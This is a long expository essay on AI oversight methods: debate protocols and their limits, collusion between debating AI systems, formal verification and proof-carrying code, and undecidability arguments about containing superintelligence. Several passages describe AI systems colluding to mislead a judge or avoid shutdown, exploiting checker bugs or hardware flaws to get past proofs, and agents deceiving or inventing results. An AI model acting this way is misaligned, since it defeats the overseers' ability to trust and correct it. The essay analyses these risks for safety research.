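Let *H* be the judge's verdict, which he computes in polynomial time. If he answers a question *q* alone, he can handle only questions in P. If Alice may give him a statement *x* to check, he can handle those in NP. If Bob may then reply with a statement *y*, Alice can win when

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

She needs a statement to which Bob has no good reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. Every question in PSPACE can be written this way with a polynomial number of turns, so each has a polynomial-time judge who gets the right answer if both debaters play optimally. Interactive proofs with one prover also cover exactly PSPACE, but the proof for debate is much simpler.

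The judge doesn't have to read much of the debate either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that for these questions, the number of places he has to look at in the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Making a question a thousand times longer adds a fixed number of places.

But optimal play may require unlimited computing power. In a debate about how many primes are below 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the judge could easily do the required work, which is a thousand additions and a test of one number of up to 302 digits. Alice, however, couldn't count the primes, because the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, or 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. They therefore present the PSPACE result as an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to achieve it.

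The debaters must also be about equally strong, or the stronger one may tell lies that the other can't refute. The judge has to be good enough too. Irving and colleagues worry that people who already believe a false statement may refuse to give it up. They also imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, which ends with an inference whose terms the judge has never met. The judge might still be able to check that the conclusion follows from statements both agents accept, but it is unclear how reliably people can do this.

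### A flaw that neither debater can find

Limited computing power puts some questions out of reach, and it can also favour the liar. Barnes and Christiano describe "obfuscated arguments" in *Debate update*, their 2020 report on debates between people about physics problems. Such an argument reaches a false conclusion through many steps, nearly all of them correct. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

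Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Bob can prove that it has smaller factors, because quick tests can recognise composite numbers without finding their factors. Alice says it has none. She picks a number *X* and argues that no prime factor is below *X* and none is above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but if he could always tell which, he could factor the number by repeatedly halving the range. If he guessed at every split, his chance of reaching the smaller factor would be around one in 2¹⁰²⁴.

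The judge can't reject every argument that Bob says contains a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same of a sound one. Barnes and Christiano admit that in the RSA example, Bob might persuade the judge that factors are hard to find, so his failure to name one wouldn't show that none exist. They saw no similar way to recognize obfuscation in the physics debates, where debaters could produce obfuscated arguments for every question under study.

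Honest arguments about the same questions were also long. Two of them had about thirty steps each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. If an argument has sixty independent steps and each is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 55%. The debaters were people working on a small set of problems, so AI systems might do better or worse, but the difficulty doesn't seem to depend on any particular human weakness.

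Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only what that debater could verify. For debaters limited to polynomial time, this lowers the upper limit on what debate can decide from PSPACE to MA, a class like NP except that the checker may use random numbers. This restriction also excludes much of what experts know, because an expert may be right to feel 90% confident from long experience with similar cases and yet have no argument that a layperson could check step by step.

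### Writing the whole argument down

One solution is to accept this limit and minimize human effort within it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, design debates that an honest agent can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

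Bob and the judge may also cross-examine Alice by questioning copies of her that can't communicate with one another. Like a rewound prover, a copy can't adjust its answer to what the others have said. The judge can therefore ask for the few earlier results the disputed step depends on, without reading the rest.

If Alice has to write out the whole argument, Bob can read all of it, so she can no longer benefit from a flaw that she can't find herself. But to defend her claim about RSA-2048 by ruling out possible factors one at a time, she would have to write down around 10³⁰⁸ divisions.

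If the argument has *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as *T* log *T*. The judge's computation grows only with log *T* and the length of a single question to a person, and the number of human judgements stays constant. This works well for the contract with a single harmful passage, where random spot checks saved no work, because Bob reads all the passages and a person has to read only one.

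Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for judgements on which people may disagree. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and Alice leaves out one study, saying its method is flawed. She has to state how likely a person is to agree with her, say 75%. If Bob objects, a number of people judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%.

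The number of judgements in this version is proportional to *K*², where *K* measures how sensitive the final result is to changes in the human answers. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than *K*δ. For a given *K*, the number of judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The published protocol takes 192*d*² log 100 samples, with *d* equal to 150*K*, or about 20 million judgements of a single step even if *K* is 1. That is too many for real people to make, though a better protocol could probably manage with far fewer.

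The protocol also requires an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument may be far too long to write down, even if the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters would then have to split the argument into parts and explore only some of them, which brings back the problem of flaws that neither debater can find.

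### Arguments that can survive a few mistakes

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate for these longer arguments. The prover splits a claim into parts, and the estimator assigns each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. The estimator can succeed without finding the flaw, as long as its probabilities are good enough that the prover can't gain an advantage by challenging the inaccurate ones. This works only if the claim can be split so that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion.

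*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in this protocol. First, it gives the right answer on average over many questions, but may get any one of them wrong. Second, although the estimator has a winning reply to every dishonest strategy, that reply may depend on the strategy in a complicated way. The paper presents a protocol that removes both weaknesses, handles the same class of claims and is simpler to run.

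Suppose Alice defends a statistical assumption by claiming that 66 of the 99 published papers on the subject support it, and everyone agrees to go by the majority. If the majority is really against the assumption, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding an error. If she had claimed a majority of 50 to 49, a single error could have changed the result, and Bob's chance of finding it might have been only one in 50. The rules therefore let Bob object that an argument is too sensitive to errors, and if he is right, Alice loses.

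Complexity theorists measure this with fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Bob gives each part of the argument a weight *t*ᵢ of at least zero. If reversing all of Alice's answers in a set of parts would overturn the conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight that meets this condition for every such set. Reversing any 17 of the 66 papers overturns the majority, so Bob gives each paper a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

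Bob then picks part *i* with probability *t*ᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would overturn it, so the false parts have a total weight of at least 1. Bob therefore picks a false part with probability at least 1/ρ. To do this, he needs to know how the parts fit together, but not whether any of them is true.

If the judge can't decide the part Bob picks, Alice splits that part too, and so on for *d* levels. If Alice's original claim is false, Bob picks a false part at every level with probability at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is one in 1,024, so 4,700 runs would expose a false claim about 99% of the time. If Alice splits every claim into 99 parts, checking every part at the fifth level would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

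The guarantee now holds for each individual claim, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only query human judgement and every part leads to a different question. In this example, even if Bob is honest, he and the judge would have to examine about 1,000 parts between them to be right 99% of the time. "Instance-optimal" in the paper's subtitle means that the bound applies to each particular claim, not just the hardest ones.

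The same bound also limits what debate can check. If one harmful clause can spoil a contract, ρ is as large as the number of clauses, and Bob has to read everything. So no debate of this kind can check an argument that fails if a single step is wrong and is too long for either debater to read. Li and colleagues think that doing better would require some way to look inside human judgement instead of only querying it, and they doubt that anyone can find formulas for human judgement like those used in interactive proofs.

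### Correct verdicts with something added

A debater who wins honestly still chooses which true things to say. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly argues that it is and wins, but she picks evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right answer about safety, but he also forms a belief about who is to blame, which the debate never tested.

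Holland and colleagues prove that this can happen in the version of doubly efficient debate for uncertain judgements. Bob and the judge can only estimate the probabilities Alice should state, so they must tolerate small errors. If she makes an error of size Δ in the same direction in each of *T* rounds, the direction can reveal information unrelated to the question. The amount revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T* until it levels off, while her chance of winning hardly changes as long as Δ is below 1/(16*d*). With *d* = 150, that limit is about 0.0004, so the effect would take roughly millions of rounds to become large. The proof shows that the rules permit this behaviour, but Holland and colleagues didn't test whether any AI system engages in it.

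They suggest letting Bob object to the average error over the last *W* rounds as well as to single errors. He can then detect a steady error of about 1/(*d*√*W*), so averaging over 10,000 rounds reveals errors a hundred times smaller than checking a single round. This gives the judge more work, and it only helps against errors that stay in the same direction. It wouldn't help with the bridge, where everything Alice said was accurate. A judge who wants to know about the maintenance would do better to hold a separate debate about it.

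### If both debaters would rather not object

All these results apply only when one of the debaters is honest. If Alice is right and plays honestly, she can win whatever Bob does, and if she is wrong, an honest Bob can win whatever she does. If both are dishonest, the judge can accept a wrong answer. For example, there are 18 primes below 64, but if Alice says there are 19 and Bob agrees, the judge writes down 19.

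The scoring gives Bob a reason to object to Alice's false answer, since he wins by exposing her. But he may care about other things more than the score. Suppose a win is worth 1 to him, and Alice's answer would lead people to do something worth 3 to each agent. Both agents would then gain from the false answer, even though the debate itself is zero-sum. Bob gets 1 by exposing Alice and 3 by keeping quiet.

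Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents for honesty, because training AI systems to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They decided this would make things worse, since the two agents could then share a reward for telling the same lie. They also note that a sufficiently capable agent might interfere with the scoring so that both sides always win.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks designers can prevent collusion, and in 2022 he criticised the common assumption that several superintelligent systems would inevitably act as one. In his view, a conspiracy is fragile if it needs many members and a single defector can ruin it. It is even more fragile if the members have different training, conflicting goals and different knowledge, can exchange little information, and don't remember earlier decisions. Designers can create these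 conditions, and often have other reasons to do so. For example, a group of different systems tends to give better answers than one, and a fixed model that treats every question as new gives more stable results.

Irving and colleagues propose debates that don't fit this description very well. They suggest using the same network for both sides, so that the debaters are equally strong. But because two copies of a network have had the same training, each can probably predict what the other will do without communicating. Drexler accepts that for some purposes people should treat several copies as a single source. Using two very different systems would reduce this risk, but they might not be equally strong.

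Yudkowsky replied that if twenty systems much smarter than their designer can all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, it is hubris to expect them to choose betrayal. They can decline to do what the designer expected without needing an ingenious scheme. Even if their goals differ, each can estimate how the others are likely to reason and cooperate with those that will probably do the same. People can't understand the systems well enough to take part in such a deal.

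Two systems with conflicting goals may still cooperate. Suppose each wants sole control of the same thing, and people will switch both off unless they work together. If each values control at 1 and every other outcome at 0, agreeing to toss a coin for control later is worth ½ to each, while being switched off is worth 0. They would be indifferent only if each counted the other's success as a loss of 1, because the coin toss would then be worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 1 = 0. Yudkowsky agrees that a system might have a reason to defect if its goals were the exact opposite of its partner's, but he doubts that anyone can build such a pair with present methods.

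A possible answer to Yudkowsky is that silence is also risky. If people stop using any system they catch lying, and any one of twenty systems might tell the truth, the safest course for each is to tell the truth first. This works better when the systems know little about one another and can't communicate, because systems that can reliably predict each other have no good reason to fear being exposed.

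Drexler points out that he needs only one arrangement of systems that wouldn't collude, while his opponents have to show that every arrangement would. He is right about the logic, and Yudkowsky grants that some sets of superintelligent systems would betray each other and that designers might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating. But an overseer also needs a reason to believe that the particular systems he built won't collude, even though they are all more intelligent than he is.

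Drexler's proposal assumes that designers control what each system knows, wants and can communicate, and that whoever hears an accusation can tell whether it is true. Such control may be hard to achieve with language models, which learn from much the same text. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the systems want something beyond their assigned task, that cooperating would help them get it, and that they can predict one another well enough to rely on that cooperation. Drexler doubts that superhuman ability has to come with such wants, since a language model trained only to predict text can know a great deal.

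The theorems about debate can't settle this dispute, because they assume an opponent that tries to win and don't show how to build one. If people can state a rule precisely enough for a program to check a proof that it holds, they don't need an opponent.

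## Proving that a program obeys a rule

A bank may want to ensure that its software never leaves an account with a negative balance. It can test a million transfers, or pay a rival programmer to look for one that breaks the rule, but either method could miss a transfer that does. The bank could instead use formal verification, which means proving that no such transfer exists. This requires a specification of the rule, a mathematical model of how the program behaves, and a proof that every run the model allows obeys the rule.

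Suppose account A holds *a* and account B holds *b*. To move an amount *n* from A to B, the program takes three steps:

1. Stop unless *n* is at least 0 and at most *a*.
2. Replace *a* with *a* − *n*.
3. Replace *b* with *b* + *n*.

The specification is that if no balance is negative before a transfer, none is negative after it. If the program stops at step 1, no balance changes. If it continues, *n* is at most *a*, so *a* − *n* is at least 0. Since *b* and *n* are both at least 0, *b* + *n* is too. No other account changes, so one transfer can't break the rule. The same argument applies to every later transfer, so the rule holds for as long as the program runs. A monitor that only watched the accounts could never establish this, no matter how long it went without seeing a negative balance.

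Suppose the programmer forgot to require that *n* is at least 0. Ordinary tests would pass, since people don't normally send negative amounts. But a customer could send −50 to someone with a balance of 20, which would take 50 from that person and leave them with −30. Anybody trying to write the proof would find the mistake even if they hadn't thought of this theft. They would get stuck at *b* + *n*, because nothing in the program stops *n* from being negative.

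The proof also depends on the model, which treats balances as whole numbers of any size. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, where the largest possible value is 2,147,483,647 and a larger result can wrap round to a negative one. If B holds 2 billion and receives 200 million, its balance can become about −2.09 billion. The proof contains no mistake, but the machine doesn't behave like the model. If the bank models 32-bit arithmetic instead, the proof fails until somebody adds a check on the size of *b* + *n*.

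The specification has gaps as well. A program that ignores every request satisfies it, and so does one that pays B without charging A. The bank can rule out the second program by requiring the total of all balances to stay the same, but a program could still send the money to the wrong person. Each missing requirement is easy to add once somebody notices it.

### A checker that doesn't have to follow the argument

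In a fully formal proof, every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. One rule allows the step from "*n* ≤ *a*" and "if *n* ≤ *a* then *a* − *n* ≥ 0" to "*a* − *n* ≥ 0". A checker compares each line with the rules and rejects the proof if any line doesn't fit. It needs no information about who wrote the proof or why the idea behind it works. The core of HOL Light, a long-established proof checker, is about 400 lines of code, so people can review all of it.

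As with Cole's factors, soundness here covers every prover, so a more intelligent agent can't get a false theorem accepted if the rules are sound and the checker has no bugs. Its greater ability only helps it prove more true theorems. But people have found bugs in established checkers that let false statements through, and a capable agent might look for another. Running each proof through two checkers written by different teams makes such a bug harder to exploit.

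The overseer must also check for steps the prover has skipped. In Lean, a language used for much recent AI mathematics, an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step or add a new axiom. Lean can list both, so the overseer can reject any proof that uses them.

In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University turned this into proof-carrying code, a protocol for accepting programs from strangers. The host computer's owner publishes a safety rule, such as "never read memory outside this region". A stranger sends a program together with a proof. The host works out from the program itself what would have to be true for the rule to hold, then checks that the proof establishes it. If it does, the host can run the program without monitoring it for breaches.

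Because the host derives the statement to be proved from the program it received, the stranger can't attach a proof about a different, safer program. If someone alters the program on the way, either the proof is no longer valid or the altered program still obeys the rule. The stranger, who may be far more capable than the host, does the hard work of finding the proof. No method can decide for every program whether it obeys such a rule, but the host doesn't need one because it can reject any program that arrives without a valid proof.

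### What a proof used to cost

Few people used such methods for large systems, because people had to write the proofs. The best-known exception is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the part of the system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code. Their proof took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, including time spent building tools.

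The proof has 23 lines for each line of code. At the same effort per line, a system of 30 million lines, roughly the size of Linux, would take about 70,000 person-years to verify. Klein and colleagues proved that the C code does only what its specification allows, assuming that the hardware, the compiler and some low-level code were correct.

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were producing formal proofs much faster than this. In August, Quartz (2026) reported, OpenAI released solutions to ten old problems in mathematics and computer science, with Lean proofs that contained no "sorry". In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* gives OpenAI's figures of about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify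 it.

The comparison with seL4 is loose, because proving a theorem about fluids is a different task from verifying thousands of lines of C. Still, a kernel of that size would probably no longer take 20 person-years to verify. Writing the proof was the largest part of that work, and it is also the part an overseer can most safely leave to an agent it doesn't trust.

### Theorems that still need a referee

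On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had tried. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, computing equivalent to about three hours on ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive public service at the time. Human referees often take months to review a single paper, so nobody could have reviewed the collection as fast as the model produced it.

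*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. The figure was still about 42% at the end of November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The share of manuscripts verified was lower, at 162 of 722 (22%), according to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026). For results without a Lean proof, a reader has to trust the model or check the argument by hand.

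OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to *New Math from OpenAI*. Lean would have rejected the faulty step, because a line with the wrong sign doesn't follow from the line before it. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims.

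Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of Lean, went through thirty manuscripts close to his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He said the community would need time to accept the results.

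Two of the most important claims show how much work Lean can save. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The manuscript is 199 pages long, but the theorem can be stated in nine lines of Lean, using the standard library's definition of the function. Leech and colleagues think this makes the statement hard to rig. A mathematician who trusts Lean can read those nine lines and the definitions they rely on, and be confident that the theorem is true.

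The other claim is that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain type, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof depends on two other results from the same collection, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. A referee therefore has to check all three manuscripts, because a mistake in either of the other two could invalidate it, as the sign error did.

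Later in October, OpenAI said its model had made progress on another famous problem, the Yang–Mills problem from theoretical physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examined it. The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Until the proof is released, others have to rely on the committee's judgment.

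### The right proof of the wrong claim

Lean can't establish that a formal statement means the same as the English sentence in a manuscript. This problem also arose with Anthropic's work on lattices. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal and English statements matched for the results with Lean proofs.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how easily a formal proof can differ from the argument it is supposed to translate. They took the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and wrote a bad proof that factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This is wrong, because at *x* = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to write their argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct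 factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted this proof, but that is no evidence that their original argument was correct.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. For example, the paper claims to control a certain function using four extra derivatives of another, but the corresponding Lean theorem requires five, so Lean hasn't verified the paper's stronger claim. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

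How much this matters depends on what the proof is for. A mathematician who reuses the paper's four-derivative estimate is relying on something no machine has checked. A host that receives a program with a proof needs only a valid proof of the right statement, whether or not it matches anyone's explanation. The host is at risk only if the statement is wrong, because it will then accept a valid proof of something it didn't need.

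Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that shows each condition in a Lean theorem beside the assumption it represents, so a paper's author can confirm them one by one without reading the Lean proof. It also marks conditions the paper left unstated. In one of the developers' own papers, the tool proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, though neither was a main result.

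This works well when the reader wrote the original and knows what it was supposed to mean, but it helps less when an AI system drafted the specification for a person who has never thought about half of its conditions.

### Attacks that nobody listed

To Dai, attackers seemed to have the advantage in every area of security except cryptography. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, argues in *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* that a proof that a program meets its specification removes much of this advantage, because the specification doesn't have to mention attacks.

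One of his examples is an internet service that adds positive numbers. Suppose its specification is that every output is positive, and somebody has proved this for all possible inputs. If an attacker could make the service run his own code, even with a trick that nobody has invented yet, he could make it output zero. The proof shows that no input leads to an output of zero, so there is no such trick. The same reasoning works for any specification that forbids at least one thing the attacker's code could do.

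As with the hashed passwords, the designer doesn't have to know any of the attacks the proof rules out. The proof rules them out for a superintelligent attacker just as it does for a human one.

The argument does need a model detailed enough to represent the attack. Many real attacks send a program more data than it has set aside memory for, so that the excess overwrites something important. A model in which memory never runs out can't represent this, so a proof about that model can't rule it out in the real program. Chlipala therefore favours verifying a system from end to end, including the connections between its parts.

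The argument also rules out only complete control. A service with a flaw that made it answer 7 to every question would still obey the rule that outputs are positive. Requiring the correct sum would rule out this flaw, but most useful software has no specification as simple as the one for addition. Chlipala accepts that a superintelligent system with wide freedom to make plans would probably defy any concise specification, and that nobody can yet prove in advance that a learned component won't behave unexpectedly. Designers may also overlook a kind of behaviour entirely, such as timing. A program can leak a secret through the time it takes to answer, even if every answer is correct.

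### Proof as a limit on superintelligence

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the much stronger claim that building AI systems to provably meet human requirements is the only path to controllable AI of human ability or greater. Their central reason is that no agent, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible. In their proposal, AI systems would write programs along with proofs that the programs are safe, and people would check the proofs with simple, trusted software. Large neural networks are hard to verify directly, so Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that automated tools could extract what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

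*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and co-authors including both men, describes a more general plan with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The proof can show that a harm is very unlikely rather than impossible.

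Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a 10-metre-high dam. According to the world model, rain raises the water by at most 0.5 metres an hour, and open gates lower it by 0.8. The system checks the level every hour and opens the gates whenever the water is above 9 metres. If the level is 9 metres or less, it can reach at most 9.5 an hour later. If it is between 9 and 9.5, the gates are open and the water falls by at least 0.3 metres over the next hour. So if the water starts below 9.5 metres, it never rises above that.

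The proof has the same form as the one for bank transfers. It would still hold if the system choosing when to open the gates were far more intelligent than the engineers, as long as it had to follow the rule above 9 metres. The engineers wouldn't need to know why it opened them at other times.

But a proof applies only while the world stays within its model. In 1963 part of a mountain slid into the reservoir behind the Vajont dam in Italy. The dam held, but a huge wave went over the top and killed about 2,000 people in the valley below. A proof based on rainfall would have remained valid, but it would not have covered a wave caused by a landslide.

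### Harms without a model

Andrew Dickson made this a general objection in 2024. A proof holds only for the model it is based on, and he argued that we have no models precise enough to prove things about the physical and social harms people most fear from advanced AI. Proving that a molecule is harmless to people, for example, would require a mathematical account of everything it might do in a human body. Proving that a message won't manipulate its reader would require a mathematical account of how people change their minds, which is the difficulty Dai had with the man in the fortress.

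One reply is that a model can be cautious without being exact. The dam's engineers can't predict tomorrow's rain, but they only need an upper limit on it. Dalrymple and his co-authors allow for models that include such uncertainty. The approach is sensible where physics sets a limit, and engineers have long relied on safety margins. It is much less useful for limiting what a system can do through persuasion. A cautious model of human readers would have to allow that almost any message might mislead somebody, so a verifier using it would reject nearly everything the system wrote.

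Another reply is to watch for signs that the model is failing. If the water rises faster than the model allows, a simple backup controller can take over and open every gate. This protects people from surprises that develop slowly enough for the gates to work. At Vajont the wave arrived within a minute or so of the slide, which was too little time for the gates to release the water.

Supporters can also limit their claims to things that can be modeled well. People designed memory, cryptographic keys, payments and network connections to behave predictably. Proofs about them could stop an AI system from reading data it has no right to or spending more than its limit. That would be useful even if nobody could prove anything about the system's advice. I think this is the most persuasive reply, but it means giving up the idea that proof alone can make a superintelligent system safe.

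Even there, the hardware can depart from the model. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could change data in a memory chip merely by reading neighbouring rows very rapidly. No proof about the program's instructions would have predicted this, because in the usual model reading one part of memory has no effect on another. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no agent can do what is mathematically impossible. But hardware can do things that are impossible in the model, and an intelligent agent that wants to get past a proof can search for them rather than wait for them to happen by accident.

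### Language models that write the rules

Most everyday tasks have no formal specification. People give an AI agent instructions in ordinary language, and it responds with a mixture of messages, searches and purchases. In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to apply formal methods to such tasks by using a language model as a translator.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800, and adds that if the trip involves a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. FormalJudge uses a language model to split the request into constraints. It then extracts the relevant facts from the record of the agent's actions, reading prices and dates directly where it can and using the language model for the rest. A conventional program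 called a solver then checks the facts against the constraints. The $750 total is within the budget, but the solver rejects the booking because the hotel stay starts a day too early.

The last step is reliable, since it only compares numbers and combines the results. But the example contains a translation error. The user wanted the hotel booking to start on the arrival day, while the formal constraint only requires it to start no earlier than that. A booking from 20 March would pass, leaving the traveller without a hotel for the first four nights. The solver cannot detect this error because it isn't given the user's request.

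Zhou and colleagues tested FormalJudge on records from seven AI models. On tasks where agents sometimes invent results instead of admitting failure, a language model judging the records by itself was right 61 to 71% of the time, and the same model using FormalJudge was right 90 to 97%. In another test, a judge with 7 billion parameters using FormalJudge detected deception by agents with 72 billion parameters more than 90% of the time, while the accuracy of ordinary language-model judges fell to 62 to 71% against agents of that size. FormalJudge was less accurate on complicated bookings and deliveries, at 64 to 82%.

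These results suggest that a weak judge does better when it answers narrow questions and leaves the logic to a solver. They are weaker evidence that the judge's verdicts are true, because a verdict counted as right if it matched the majority vote of three leading language models. If all three missed the same deception, a judge that also missed it would have been counted as right. FormalJudge also checks one run at a time, whereas the proof about bank transfers covered every run.

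Zhou and colleagues' claim that the system is immune to persuasion holds for the solver, which works only from facts and ignores the agent's explanations. But the language model that supplies some of those facts still reads material the agent has produced. If it accepts an invented file as genuine, the solver will reason correctly from a false premise. The researchers acknowledge that most of the remaining errors come from splitting up the request and extracting the facts, and that formal verification can't remove these errors.

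Agents can also use the constraints as feedback. When Claude Opus 4.5 received a list of the constraints it had violated and tried again, its safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8% in three rounds. This is a real improvement if the constraints are right. If they are slightly wrong, an agent that keeps revising until its work passes the solver's check may still produce the wrong result, as in the example of the hotel from 20 March.

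A more intelligent agent could write better constraints than these, and could probably prove that its own work satisfies them. A small checker could confirm the proof without any human judgment. But the overseer would still have to decide whether the agent chose the right constraints, which requires knowing what people wanted and noticing what the agent left out.

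## Properties that no checker can decide

Even if the overseer has found exactly the right constraints, he still needs a proof for every program he wants to run, and some of those proofs may be very hard to find. A checker that could decide whether any program obeys the constraints would make this easier, but no such checker can exist for most interesting constraints.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

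In 1936 Alan Turing asked whether a general method could determine if a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could always determine this correctly. Someone could then write a program C that reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. C runs forever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no".

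When C is given its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no program can do what H was supposed to do. This is the halting problem, and computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

A program can still answer the question correctly in many cases. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that any algorithm for the halting problem must fail on infinitely many inputs but may succeed on others. If it failed on only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of the right answers for those.

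In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that the same difficulty affects almost everything people might want to know about what a program does. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, and if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's result doesn't cover properties of a program's text, and some of these are easy to check, such as whether the program has fewer than a hundred lines.

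A method that could always decide whether a program accepts exactly one password would also solve the halting problem. To decide whether a program T stops, one could take a login program that accepts exactly one password, make it run T first, and apply the method to the result. The modified program accepts exactly one password if T stops and none if T runs forever.

### A checker for harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this argument to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They imagine a function Harm(*R*, *D*) that decides whether running program *R* on input *D* would harm people. A second function blocks the program if the answer is "yes" and otherwise lets it run.

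They then describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes a program *T* and an input *I* and does two things:

1. Run *T* on *I*.
2. Harm people.

The first step is harmless because *T* has no contact with the outside world. The program reaches the second step only if *T* stops. So HaltHarm harms people exactly when *T* stops on *I*, and a correct Harm function would solve the halting problem. Since no program can solve that problem, a correct Harm function can't exist.

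This proves that no procedure can sort *all* programs into harmful and harmless ones. To apply this result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and that its language includes an explicit operation that harms people. They conclude that containing such a machine is impossible in principle, and that in practice people would have to accept at least a small error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful.

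Their definition of containment is very demanding, however. The control has to block the machine whenever it would do harm and allow it to act in every other case. An overseer who blocks everything he can't prove harmless doesn't meet this definition, because he sometimes blocks a harmless program. The theorem implies that he must make some errors, but they can all be of this kind, so he might never let a harmful program through.

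### Admitting only programs built for checking

Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that powerful AI can't be contained, but even he notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. This is the main objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) from CSER, a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Engineers can write programs that are easy to check, and they can refuse to run the rest, as the host does with proof-carrying code.

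Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they think a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change would need a general programming language and would take the state of the world as its input. CSER answers that the problems people want solved aren't arbitrary, so even a system better than people at every task they routinely face doesn't have to run arbitrary programs.

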